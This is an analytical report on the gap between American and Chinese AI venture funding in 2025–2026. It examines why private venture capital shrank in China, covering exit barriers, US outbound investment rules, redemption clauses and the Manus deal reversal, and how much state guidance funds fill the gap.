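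The gap is much narrower in totals over many years than in 2025 alone in both databases, but they disagree widely on its size. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), based on OECD data from September 2025, shows cumulative AI venture capital of $598 billion in the United States and $276 billion in China, or 46 percent as much. Quid's totals since 2013 are $757.3 billion and $131.8 billion, or 17 percent. However, these totals include older investments, such as those made in face recognition in 2018, that do not pay for training language models now.

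### The rebound in 2026

Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, exceeding their total for all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026), which cites the startup database ITjuzi. American AI companies raised $355.9 billion in the same six months, so the Chinese total was about 13 percent of the American one.

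Most of this apparently large improvement on the 5 percent of 2025 comes from mixing databases. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) gives a Chinese total of $16.2 billion for the first quarter. PitchBook counted $9.1 billion up to 12 April. If PitchBook's count stayed that far below the Chinese one through June, it would show about $25 billion for the half-year, or 7 percent of the American total.

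Comparing growth rates leads to the same conclusion and avoids the problem of mismatched definitions. Chinese investment in AI and robotics rose by 212 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to more than 400 billion yuan (about $60 billion), according to TMTPost. Over the same months, AI companies took 82.7 percent of American deal value, or $427 billion, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). If AI's share in the first nine months of 2025 was the same 65 percent as in the full year, American AI funding grew by about 170 percent, and China closed only a little of the relative gap.

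Chinese investors have also shifted heavily toward AI. AI and robotics took about 43 percent of Chinese venture and private equity investment in the first nine months. By PitchBook's narrower measure, AI made up 38.1 percent of Chinese venture deal value in early 2026, nearly twice its share in 2025.

The gap seems to have been much smaller in the third quarter. Subtracting the half-year totals from the nine-month totals leaves about $71 billion for American AI companies and about $15 billion, or 21 percent as much, for Chinese ones. This ratio is very rough because the two Chinese totals come from different sources, both are rounded down, and only the later one includes robotics. But a smaller gap would be expected, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic closed a huge round that quarter.

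Chinese funding is also becoming more concentrated. The 30 largest recipients took about 170 billion yuan in the first half, more than half of all Chinese AI funding, according to TMTPost's *2026中美创投*. They averaged about $850 million each, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $172 billion in the first quarter alone, an average of $57 billion each. China's fourth-quarter figures will include the 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.7 billion) that DeepSeek raised in late October, which is about 1.5 times what PitchBook counted for all Chinese AI startups in 2025.

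### What AI venture figures leave out

Some of the most important AI developers raise little or no venture capital. Google and Alibaba pay for their models out of company funds, so the totals above exclude their spending on research and data centres.

China trails by much less in capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Lang and colleagues put the 2025 total at more than $400 billion for the largest American technology companies and $63 billion for the Chinese ones, a ratio of roughly 6 to 1. Lee cites estimates from the investment firm Capital Group of $425 billion for American companies and $57 billion for Chinese ones in 2025, rising to $791 billion and $118 billion in 2026. The 2026 estimates would put Chinese spending at 15 percent of American spending.

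Not all of this spending is for AI, and adding it to venture capital would count some money twice, because startups use much of what they raise to rent the data centres that the large companies build. But comparing venture funding alone clearly exaggerates how far China is behind in total AI spending.

Stanford HAI warns that its private investment figures also leave out China's government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. This is less of a problem in PitchBook's data, which includes state investors in many rounds.

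Venture capital totals also leave out money raised through stock market listings. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to TMTPost, about ten times as much as PitchBook counted for all Chinese AI startups in 2025. If OpenAI also lists, American AI venture funding could fall sharply. The ratio would then make China look much closer, even though American developers had more money than ever.

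## Why did private venture capital shrink in China?

Private venture capital shrank in China mainly because investors could no longer count on selling their shares. Between 2020 and 2023, Beijing restricted the largest internet companies, big Chinese listings in New York almost stopped, and regulators slowed new listings on the mainland. Foreign investors withdrew, and financial rules from 2018 had already cut off much of the private Chinese money that might have replaced theirs.

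Venture deal value fell by more than half in both China and the United States between 2021 and 2023, as interest rates rose, so part of the decline was not specific to China. American investors then returned for the AI boom while private investors in China mostly stayed away, so the causes specific to China matter most for explaining this later period.

### How dollar funds financed the first internet companies

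Chinese governments had supported startups since the 1980s, but the venture industry grew quickly only when foreign firms became active in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to the PitchBook note *Examining US Investments in China* (Navas and Gao, 2023). Foreign firms could list the companies they backed on overseas exchanges, while their Chinese rivals had few ways to exit their investments. IDG and Goldman Sachs helped fund the generation of companies that included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and dollar funds later backed ByteDance, Meituan and Pinduoduo.

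China bars or limits foreign ownership in many industries, including telecommunications and internet news. Startups got around this with a structure called a variable interest entity (VIE). The founders set up a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors buy shares in it. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with the Chinese company that holds the licences and runs the business. Those contracts give the subsidiary control of the business and a claim on its profits.

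The Cayman company can then list in New York, but its shareholders own no part of the Chinese business. The legal scholar Kailiang Ma notes on the blog of ECGI, a corporate governance institute, that it remains uncertain whether Chinese courts would enforce the contracts.

VIEs have since become much less common. The Chinese law firm Han Kun used them in about 36 percent of its deals in 2017 and 9 percent in 2024 (Han Kun 2026).

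Dollar funds were also larger than yuan funds, and Navas and Gao found them more active in industries that needed heavy spending early on, when the return was still unclear. Frontier AI developers fit that description well. Yuan funds tended to prefer slower and steadier businesses.

Foreign participation peaked in 2018, when rounds with at least one foreign investor made up 54.8 percent of Chinese deal value, according to ChinaTalk. By 2023 the share had fallen to about 20 percent. Both figures count the full value of each round, so foreign investors' own share was smaller. The year 2018 was also exceptional because Ant Group, a financial technology company spun off from Alibaba, raised $14 billion in a single round, about 11 percent of PitchBook's total for Greater China that year.

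### What cut off the money

The first funding to shrink came from Chinese savers. Banks had been selling them short-term investment products and passing the proceeds through layers of other vehicles, some of which invested in venture funds. ChinaTalk describes these structures as the industry's largest source of private Chinese money. In 2018, new asset management rules restricted the layering and required products that held unlisted shares to last as long as the investments did. Most savers presumably did not want to lock up their money for that long.

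In November 2020, regulators cancelled Ant's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin (Olcott, Financial Times, 2024), and investors lost what would have been an enormous exit. Regulators then began a wider campaign against technology companies. In 2021 they fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour, then turned to Tencent, Meituan and others.

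The campaign hurt venture funds badly because they depend on a few very large successes. If the state may step in once a company becomes dominant, investors have to expect lower returns from their most successful companies, which makes the whole portfolio less attractive.

The case of the ride-hailing company DiDi showed that even a completed listing might not be safe. Chinese regulators opened a cybersecurity investigation into the company days after it listed in New York in mid-2021. They stopped DiDi from registering new users and had its apps removed from app stores. DiDi left the New York exchange in June 2022.

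US law also threatened investors' ability to exit through American stock listings. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 allowed regulators to remove companies from US exchanges if US inspectors could not examine their auditors, and China had long refused such inspections. China gave the inspectors access in 2022, which eased the threat, but large listings did not return.

| Year | Deal value with US investors ($ billion) | AI deals with US investors ($ billion) | Venture-backed Chinese listings in the US |
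|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48.5 | 7.6 | 17 |
| 2019 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 17 |
| 2020 | 35.6 | 9.9 | 18 |
| 2021 | 45.4 | 8.5 | 19 |
| 2022 | 14.5 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2023, to 12 July | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3 |

These figures come from Navas and Gao, who count the Chinese offices of American firms as US investors. Small companies kept listing in New York. Caixin's *China’s PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024) cites Deloitte data showing 37 Chinese listings there in 2023, two more than in 2020. But the 2023 listings raised $827 million in total, compared with $13.7 billion in 2020.

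Other exchanges did not make up the difference. The value of listings by venture-backed mainland companies in New York, Hong Kong and mainland China fell from $161 billion in 2021 to $14 billion in 2022. In August 2023, China's securities regulator signalled that it would limit new mainland listings. Chinese companies raised 48.3 billion yuan from listings in the first half of 2024, 79 percent less than a year earlier.

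Chinese AI companies also took longer to exit. The median time was five to six years for those that exited in the late 2010s and nearly ten by 2025, according to Tng and George. This is a particular problem for Chinese funds, which usually have shorter lives than Western ones.

Weak exits also left limited partners with less money for new funds. Dollar funds' share of the money that funds raised in China fell from nearly 14 percent in 2021 to 1.3 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to Zero2IPO figures in China Daily's *Dollar funds driving China VC charge*. State bodies came to supply most of the remaining money.

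The number of new companies also fell, although the most widely quoted figures probably exaggerate the drop. Olcott cites ITjuzi data showing 51,302 startups founded in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023. Young companies often enter databases only when they raise money or attract attention, so the counts for recent years are too low. PitchBook still counted 7,033 venture deals in Greater China in 2023.

### The US outbound investment rule

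On 9 August 2023, President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The Treasury Department's rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025, ban some investments and require investors to report others to the department.

The rules bar US investors from backing a Chinese company that develops AI for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The limit is 10<sup>24</sup> for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Investors must report deals with companies that train other models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations or develop AI for certain other purposes, such as cybersecurity and controlling robots.

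Under this test, even a leading Chinese developer could escape the ban in early 2025. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, or piece of text, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

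That is well above the reporting threshold but only a third of the level that triggers the ban, so a successor that used just over three times as much computation would trigger the ban.

The ban lets investors keep stakes they already held. It also covers some companies outside China, including American startups owned by Chinese nationals. Navas and Gao noted that the 2023 order exempted LPs' commitments to Chinese funds. The final rules narrowed this exemption to commitments that are either no more than $2 million or made to funds that promise by contract not to use the LP's money for restricted deals.

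In December 2025, Congress put the controls into a statute and added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies they cover. It gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

The rule denies Chinese developers the help that comes with US investment as well as the money, as American policymakers intended. A well-known US investor can advise a startup's managers and help it find recruits, customers and later funding.

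### Did the rule cause the retreat?

Most American investors had pulled back before Biden signed the order. The value of rounds with US investors fell by 68 percent in 2022, and four weeks before the signing, the total for 2023 was $3.2 billion. US limited partners made 31 commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2022, down from 107 in 2018. S&P Global's *US private equity deals in mainland China plunge* (2023) reports a similar drop in combined venture and private equity investment, from $3.03 billion in the first quarter of 2022 to $400 million a year later.

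A rule about three technologies also can't explain such a broad fall. Investment in rounds with US investors fell by $30.9 billion in 2022. AI and semiconductor deals account for at most $6.6 billion of that, so at least 78% of the decline was in other industries.

Evidence from after the order is more mixed. *2024 Greater China Private Capital Breakdown* (Gao, 2024) reports that US investors took part in 13.7 percent of venture deals in Greater China in 2021. Their share had already fallen to about 5 percent in 2023 and stayed there in the first half of 2024.

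S&P Global (2024), by contrast, found that American investment in China fell by 88.9 percent between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, to $650 million, but the number of deals fell by only 24 percent. S&P's two reports together imply that about $5.4 billion of the total for the first half of 2023 came in the second quarter, probably from one or a few very large deals. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the order affected ordinary investors.

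Some investors may have left early because they expected restrictions. In July 2023, a congressional committee was already investigating American firms, including GGV Capital and Qualcomm Ventures, over their investments in Chinese AI companies. ChinaTalk reports that many international firms split off their Chinese businesses or left in the 17 months between the order and its enforcement. Still, the expectation of a rule on AI and chips can hardly explain why Americans stopped funding Chinese consumer companies in 2022.

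Most of the retreat therefore happened before the rule, though the rule probably sped up the end of it. The rule may matter more now, because Chinese AI companies have become attractive again and some American investors would presumably like to return.

### Chinese limits on foreign investors and the Manus case

Foreign investors also worry about Chinese restrictions. Those who had been active in China told Gao their biggest concern was whether they could take their gains out of the country. China controls the movement of money across its borders and can add to its list of industries with limits on foreign ownership.

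In 2026 China also reversed Meta's completed purchase of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. The American venture firm Benchmark then led a $75 million funding round. Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, which allowed it to avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

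Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, an excellent result for investors who had backed it only months before. In April 2026, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the companies to undo the sale on national security grounds. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion towards a buyback (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). A week later, *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal* (Mullick, 2026) reported that the original investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion.

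In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data created since Meta bought it, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Investors learned from this that moving a company to Singapore may not free it from Chinese control, and that a sale can be reversed after the buyer has paid. Bohan Lou, an American venture investor, says in Manifold's *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou* that Manus's backers had already passed the proceeds on to their limited partners.

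Beijing also tightened control over new investment. After the Manus sale, the NDRC told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government approval, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. An American fund that wants a stake in one of these developers may now need to satisfy both governments.

### How redemption clauses discourage risk

As exits became scarce, investors turned to redemption clauses, which many had treated as a formality. These clauses require a startup to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, usually a stock market listing within a few years. In 2025, 80 percent of Han Kun's deals included such a clause, and founders shared the liability in roughly four-fifths of those.

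Suppose an investor pays 50 million yuan for 10 percent of a startup, which promises to list within five years. Simple interest is 8 percent a year, about the average in Han Kun's deals. If the startup fails to list, it owes

50 + (50 × 0.08 × 5) = 70 million yuan.

If a company owes an investor 70 million yuan but has only 20 million left, a founder who is fully liable owes the other 50 million. Many contracts limit this liability to the founder's shares or their value. With ordinary shares, the investor would bear the loss.

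About a third of Han Kun's contracts with redemption clauses let every investor demand a buyback as soon as one does. If investors had put in 200 million yuan on the terms above and all demanded buybacks, the startup would owe 280 million yuan at once.

This can change which projects founders attempt. Suppose our founder owns half the company and has two plans. The safe plan is certain to end in a listing that values the company at 500 million yuan. The risky plan has a 10 percent chance of making the company worth 10 billion yuan and otherwise fails. The founder's half is worth 250 million yuan under the safe plan and an average of 500 million under the risky one.

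The clause lowers the risky plan's average value only to 455 million yuan, still far more than the safe plan's. But it also gives the founder a 90 percent chance of owing 50 million yuan, which most people could never repay. Many founders would understandably choose the safe plan, and training a frontier model looks much more like the risky one.

Redemption clauses were common long before the downturn, so they did not start it. Investors seldom enforced them while gains from successful companies covered losses from failed ones, but that changed when limited partners began pressing for their money. Shenzhen Capital Group, a large state-backed investor, published at least 41 tenders for legal work from the start of 2023 to the summer of 2024, and 35 of them concerned buybacks. ChinaTalk reports that guidance from China's Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to use the right once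 it arises, which encourages them to act before others do.

Some funds now ask founders to risk personal assets at the outset. One investor told Olcott that founders had to put their "house and car on the line", and that the fund had turned down a profitable, growing company because its founder refused. Some state LPs also asked fund managers to guarantee returns of 6 to 8 percent a year. Such a guarantee gives a manager good reason to avoid risky investments. Several firms told Olcott that they now looked mostly at manufacturers, which they considered less risky.

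Investors often recover little from buyback claims. Caixin cites a study by the law firm Lifeng Partners, which reviewed court decisions and found that courts supported investors in more than 82 percent of buyback disputes. But investors recovered all their money in only 4.62 percent of the cases that reached enforcement. One reason is that companies that miss their targets are often short of cash. Ma also points to a legal obstacle. A Chinese company must formally reduce its capital before it can buy back shares, which requires notice to creditors and the approval of shareholders, including founders who may not want to cooperate.

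There is little direct evidence that redemption clauses reduce innovation. *Venture Capital Contract Design and Innovation* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied 741 early funding contracts of American startups from 2002 to 2016. Startups whose contracts protected investors more strongly against losses produced fewer patents and citations, with the largest difference in the second year after funding. Investors may demand more protection from startups that already look weak, which could explain part of the difference. The protections studied were not redemption clauses and put no personal debt on founders, so the effect in China could be stronger.

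The loss of dollar funds probably made contracts harsher on average. In 2025, founders were personally exposed in about three-quarters of Han Kun's onshore deals, where investors buy shares in a Chinese company directly, compared with a little over 40 percent of its deals that used an offshore holding company. Founders have begun to resist, and the share of Han Kun's deals with a redemption clause fell to its lowest in nine years. But part of that drop came from a growing number of clients that operate mainly in the United States, where such clauses are less common.

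### The partial return of foreign money

Foreign investors have started to come back, especially for AI. Rounds that included them made up 3.7 percent of Chinese AI deal value in 2023, 7.1 percent in 2025 and 21.6 percent from January to 12 April 2026, according to Tng and George. The 2026 figure is based on only about eight of the 286 deals, or 2.9 percent.

That 21.6 percent is not comparable with the 54.8 percent of 2018, because the 2018 figure covers all industries. PitchBook's AI figures also conflict with one another. Tng and George put the foreign share at no more than about 10 percent between 2018 and 2021, but Navas and Gao's figure for AI rounds with US investors in 2018 is 42 percent of Tng and George's total for that year. Navas and Gao define a US investor broadly, which probably explains much of the difference.

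Deals in foreign currencies show a clearer recovery. Their number more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to 210, and their disclosed value rose sixfold to 67.3 billion yuan, according to Digital Today. That was 29 percent of all the money in Chinese private market deals. But some of that money may be Chinese, because large Chinese companies and wealthy families also invest dollars they hold abroad.

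Better exits help explain the recovery. Exits by Chinese AI companies were worth $25.9 billion in the first 15 weeks of 2026, more than in any full year since 2021. Most of the recent value has come from listings in Hong Kong. In mid-2025, at least six established Chinese firms, including Moonshot investor Monolith, were already raising more than $2 billion for new dollar funds.

Much of the new foreign money comes from outside the United States. Duane Kuang, founding managing partner of the Chinese venture firm Qiming, told The Information that investors from Europe, the Middle East and other parts of Asia were already moving in, while American investors were still hesitating. He considers Americans the most willing to fund breakthrough technology and has urged them to return.

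## How much of the gap does Chinese state money fill?

State money has replaced much of the private capital that left Chinese venture funds, but it closes only a small part of the gap in AI funding. In 2025 Chinese AI startups raised about 5 percent as much as American ones. Adding a generous estimate of yearly guidance fund investment raises the figure to about 16 percent. Until late 2026, very little state money went to companies that train frontier models, and far more went to chip makers, robot makers and thousands of small local companies.

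The state is now the main source of money for investment funds in China. State-owned investors made 82 percent of limited partners' new contributions in 2024, according to ChinaTalk. The data firm Zerone put the state's share of committed capital above 90 percent in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021 (cited in Chen 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). State-backed managers ran 71 percent of the market's capital in the first half of 2026, according to Zero2IPO (cited in Yue 2026, *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem*). That is less than the share the state supplies, probably because private managers also take state money.

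New rules are likely to increase the state's share. In June 2026 China's cabinet tightened its regulation of private funds, and no new manager registered that month. Over the first half of the year, 18 managers left the register for every one that joined. Yue writes that regulators ask independent teams who their LPs will be before approving them, but LPs want to see the approval before they commit. A team backed by a state-owned company usually avoids this problem because it already has its money.

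These shares, like most Chinese statistics, cover private equity as well as venture capital. Chinese funds of both kinds raised 1.05 trillion yuan (about $157 billion) in the first half of 2026, about six times the amount KPMG counted as raised by venture funds in all countries outside the United States.

### How the money reaches a company

The national venture capital guidance fund, which China launched in December 2025, shows how the system works. The central government put 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) into a national fund company, which invests in three regional funds: one for the Beijing area, one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and one for Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. Local governments, state-owned companies and financial institutions can add their own money.

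The regional funds invest some money directly and put some into smaller sub-funds, which private venture firms typically manage. Private investors mostly join at the sub-fund level, and the sub-fund's manager then buys shares in startups. Officials expect more than 600 sub-funds, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). The first batch had 49, according to Zhu's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (2025).

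The government hopes that its 100 billion yuan will attract enough other money to reach 1 trillion. The regional funds have more than 50 billion yuan each, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025), or at least 150 billion together. If that is right, about 850 billion still has to come from investors further down the chain. (ChinaTalk gives lower figures for the regional funds, of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan in registered capital each.)

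To attract private investors, state LPs often agree to take losses first. Kwan explains in *China’s VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital* that private LPs commonly get back their original investment and an agreed return before state LPs get anything.

For example, suppose private LPs put 600 million yuan into a sub-fund and state LPs put in 400 million. The private LPs are due 750 million, including their agreed return. If the fund's investments bring in only 900 million, the private LPs still receive their 750 million and the state LPs receive the remaining 150 million. If they had split the proceeds in proportion to their contributions, the private LPs would have received 540 million and lost 60 million.

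Even so, Kwan finds that guidance funds and their sub-funds have attracted only limited private money. State control may be one reason. ChinaTalk reports that guidance funds are often much more involved than Western LPs, and that some choose the companies themselves or require private managers to clear every decision with them.

Guidance funds are only one kind of state LP. Others include city-owned investment companies, which borrow and reinvest their profits, and state-owned businesses, which invest cash from their main operations. Hefei, a city in eastern China, used its investment company to rescue the display maker BOE and the electric carmaker NIO. In return, the companies had to move production lines or headquarters to the city. Both were already on the stock market, so these deals would not appear in venture statistics.

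### Why the headline totals differ

Published totals for guidance funds range from under $1 trillion to almost $1.8 trillion, largely because they measure money at different stages. Suppose a city announces a fund with a target of 10 billion yuan. If LPs sign contracts for 6 billion, that is the fund's committed capital. It may have collected only 3 billion of this so far, which is its paid-in capital, and invested 2 billion in companies. Only the amount invested is comparable with deal value.

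| Total | What it measures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 13 trillion yuan ($1.78 trillion) | Probably targets | Guidance funds in CVSource's database |
| 10.39 trillion yuan ($1.44 trillion) | Targets | 2,023 funds, end of 2024 |
| 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) | Commitments | 2,178 funds, including infrastructure partnerships, end of 2024 |
| 6.44 trillion yuan ($895 billion) | Commitments | The 2,023 funds left without those partnerships, end of 2024 |
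| $912 billion | Probably the funds' capital | 1,863 funds, mid-2023 |
| $184 billion | Investment in AI companies | 9,623 companies, 2000 to 2023 |

*Financing Technological Innovation in China* (Li and Ban, 2025) gives the highest figure, but calls it "target capital" in one place and accumulated capital in another. The figure is probably a target, since it is more than twice the commitments Zero2IPO found for funds of this kind.

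Zero2IPO's figure of 7.7 trillion yuan includes funds for infrastructure partnerships, in which the state and private companies jointly pay for public works. Without those funds, commitments come to 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62 percent of the remaining funds' target. These commitments are promised money, based on each fund's registered capital, and Kwan mentions disputes over limited partners that failed to pay what they had promised.

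The $912 billion is probably the government funds' total capital rather than the amount they invested. Beraja and colleagues call it total capital in their data section, but their introduction says the funds invested that much over the decade to mid-2023. Zero2IPO, one of their sources, later counted $895 billion in commitments for a similar number of funds. Their AI figures also imply that the funds invested less than $912 billion, because the $184 billion that went to AI was 23 percent of investment, which puts the total at about $800 billion.

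So the $912 billion and the 6.44 trillion yuan are probably two estimates of nearly the same pool of money, and adding them would count it twice. Dividing $912 billion by ten doesn't give a reliable figure for yearly venture investment. The result, $91 billion, is almost as much as PitchBook counted for all Chinese venture deals in 2022.

### The main national funds

The central government has put much more money into chips than into AI companies. Its chip fund, often called the "Big Fund", has raised money in three phases since 2014. Its investors include the finance ministry, China Development Bank, China Tobacco and China Mobile.

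| Fund | Year | Size (billion yuan) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| Chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 | The same industry |
| Chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 | The same industry, with more for AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 | Young companies across the AI supply chain |
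| Venture guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 | Very young technology companies |

The three phases of the chip fund add up to about 687 billion yuan, more than eleven times the size of the AI fund. Kwan says the chip fund has invested about 700 billion yuan. That is so close to the combined size of the three phases that it probably includes money the fund has yet to spend. Companies funded in the first phase included SMIC, which makes chips for other companies, and the memory maker YMTC.

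The industry and finance ministries set up the AI fund days after Washington tightened its chip export controls. It invests in computing, data, and uses of AI such as robots and self-driving cars. Part of its 60 billion yuan came from the chip fund's third phase, so adding the two funds' sizes would count that money twice.

The venture guidance fund has a 20-year life, with ten years for investing and ten for selling its stakes. It must put at least 70 percent of its money into seed and early-stage companies. It gives priority to companies worth less than 500 million yuan (about $71 million) and invests at most 50 million yuan ($7 million) at a time, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025).

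### What Beraja and colleagues found

Beraja and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on where government venture money goes. They combined two Chinese investment databases with the registration records of 80 million companies. Because most government money passes through other funds, they used shareholder records to trace it through up to four layers, linking more than 90 percent of the money to companies that produce goods or services.

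They found AI companies by searching business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "robotics" and "big data". This gave them about 1.4 million companies, of which 9,623 had received government venture money. The Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, mistakenly describes all 1.4 million as recipients.

Government funds put 23 percent of their investment into AI and private funds put 21 percent of theirs, but they chose different places and companies. Private funds clustered in rich coastal provinces and were almost absent from some poorer ones. Government funds were spread across the country much as AI companies were, with a somewhat larger presence in poor provinces. In those provinces, a larger share of government money came from funds based in the same region as the company.

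Government funds also chose companies that had produced less AI software. At the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced three times as much as the average government-backed one. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by about 500 percent, a faster rate than that of the privately backed companies. The privately backed companies still produced more software in total.

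A high growth rate is easier to reach from a low starting point. Suppose a government-backed company starts with two software products and a privately backed one with six. Growth of 500 percent takes the first company to 12 products, while growth of 400 percent takes the second to 30. The second company adds more than twice as many products despite its lower growth rate.

Of the AI companies, 4,115 received both government and private money, and the government invested first in about 71 percent of them. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. The difference was largest for companies with below-average software output. Beraja and colleagues take this to mean that private investors learn something from the government's choice, perhaps that a company fits well with future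 policy.

This interpretation is plausible, but the study can't show that government investment caused either the growth or the later private investment, because nobody assigned the money at random. Government funds may have been good at finding companies that would have grown anyway. Private funds may have followed because a government shareholder can bring subsidies, land and official contacts. Government funds may also have come first because they were required to invest early, even if private investors paid no attention to their choices.

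The investment databases also probably over-represent successful and well-known deals. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed on whether the gains justified the cost. But their results count against the idea that officials usually waste the money on failing companies or friends, because one would then expect the companies to do much worse.

A more basic limitation for frontier AI is that the study ends in 2023 and counts software products. A company can produce dozens of these without training a large model.

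### Does this money pay for frontier training?

Most guidance funds spread their money too widely to suit frontier developers. The $184 billion went to 9,623 companies in more than 20,000 transactions, averaging about $19 million per company and $9 million per transaction. The total, invested over 24 years, is less than the roughly $207 billion that American AI startups raised in 2025.

The venture guidance fund will spread its money even more thinly. If it reaches 1 trillion yuan and every investment is at the 50 million yuan limit, it will make 20,000 investments. Leading model developers are already far too large for it. Moonshot, for example, was worth $10 billion in January 2026, about 140 times the fund's preferred maximum valuation. The national AI fund can make larger investments, but OpenAI's $122 billion round was about 15 times the size of that entire fund.

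The 16 percent estimate at the start of this section counts as much state money as the data reasonably allow. It assumes that guidance funds made all $184 billion of their AI investments after the start of 2015, which works out to about $22 billion a year. Adding that to PitchBook's $10.5 billion for Chinese AI startups in 2025 gives $32.5 billion, or 16 percent of the American total. Doubling the state's contribution, in case it has grown since 2023, gives 26 percent.

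Both results are probably too high. PitchBook already includes many rounds with state investors, so the calculation counts some money twice. Beraja and colleagues also define an AI company extremely broadly. Their total for government money alone is well above the $105 billion that PitchBook counted from all investors in Chinese AI startups between 2016 and 2023.

PitchBook's data on individual deals suggest that the state concentrates on hardware. Tng and George count more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, about one in seven of the year's AI deals. Before 2018, there were fewer than ten such deals a year. Government participation was unusually high in semiconductors, while ordinary venture firms led most software deals. These figures exclude state money invested through privately managed funds. Beraja and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the government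 investments in AI they traced were direct.

The state has also favoured robots. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that named humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology, and provinces and cities soon set up funds for them. In the first nine months of 2025, startups building robots and other AI-controlled machines raised about 50 billion yuan from state and private investors in 610 rounds, almost as much as the full size of the national AI fund.

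State investment in chips could still help model developers if it leads to better or cheaper Chinese AI chips, because every developer could then train more for the same money. But this would take years, and meanwhile a developer can't use a chip factory's capital to pay its researchers or rent servers.

The clearest sign of a change is DeepSeek's October 2026 round. State investors supplied about 27 percent of its 105.5 billion yuan, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. That comes to about $4.3 billion, slightly more than PitchBook counted for all Chinese AI software startups in 2025. Most of it came from state-owned telecom and financial companies. The national AI fund put in only 1 billion yuan, the same as in DeepSeek's first round, where the state's total share was 2 percent. (KPMG had described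 that fund's part in the first round as significant, which now looks wrong.)

The state can therefore pay for frontier training, but large state-owned companies are much better placed to do it than guidance funds. These companies have their own cash, and one of them can invest several billion yuan in a single developer.

### Is the money well spent?

Critics of guidance funds often object first to local reinvestment requirements. A city that puts money into a sub-fund usually requires the manager to invest a multiple of that sum in local companies. If the city contributes 100 million yuan and the multiple is 1.5, the manager must invest 150 million yuan locally, even if they know of better companies elsewhere. Kwan argues that this lowers the quality of investments.

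Li and Ban view these conditions more favourably, as a way to spread innovation across the country. The study by Beraja and colleagues gives this view some support. Companies with money from a government fund in their own region produced more software by 2023 than those with money from government funds elsewhere, although the two groups had started at about the same level. Companies backed by local private funds had a similar advantage, so local knowledge may explain the result better than the conditions do.

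Local officials' short terms in office are a second problem. Guidance funds usually last 15 to 20 years on paper, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review. Leia Wang, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who interviewed Chinese investors for ChinaTalk, found that, as a result, money meant as long-term investment at the national level comes with pressure for quick returns by the time a company gets it. The redemption clauses that many private managers use add to the pressure.

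State managers also have a duty to preserve and increase the value of state assets, which is hard to reconcile with investments that often fail. A manager who loses public money may be held responsible, and Kwan finds that many therefore prefer older, safer companies. Some deals also need approval from several government agencies after the fund's own committee has agreed, and the chance to invest may pass before the agencies decide.

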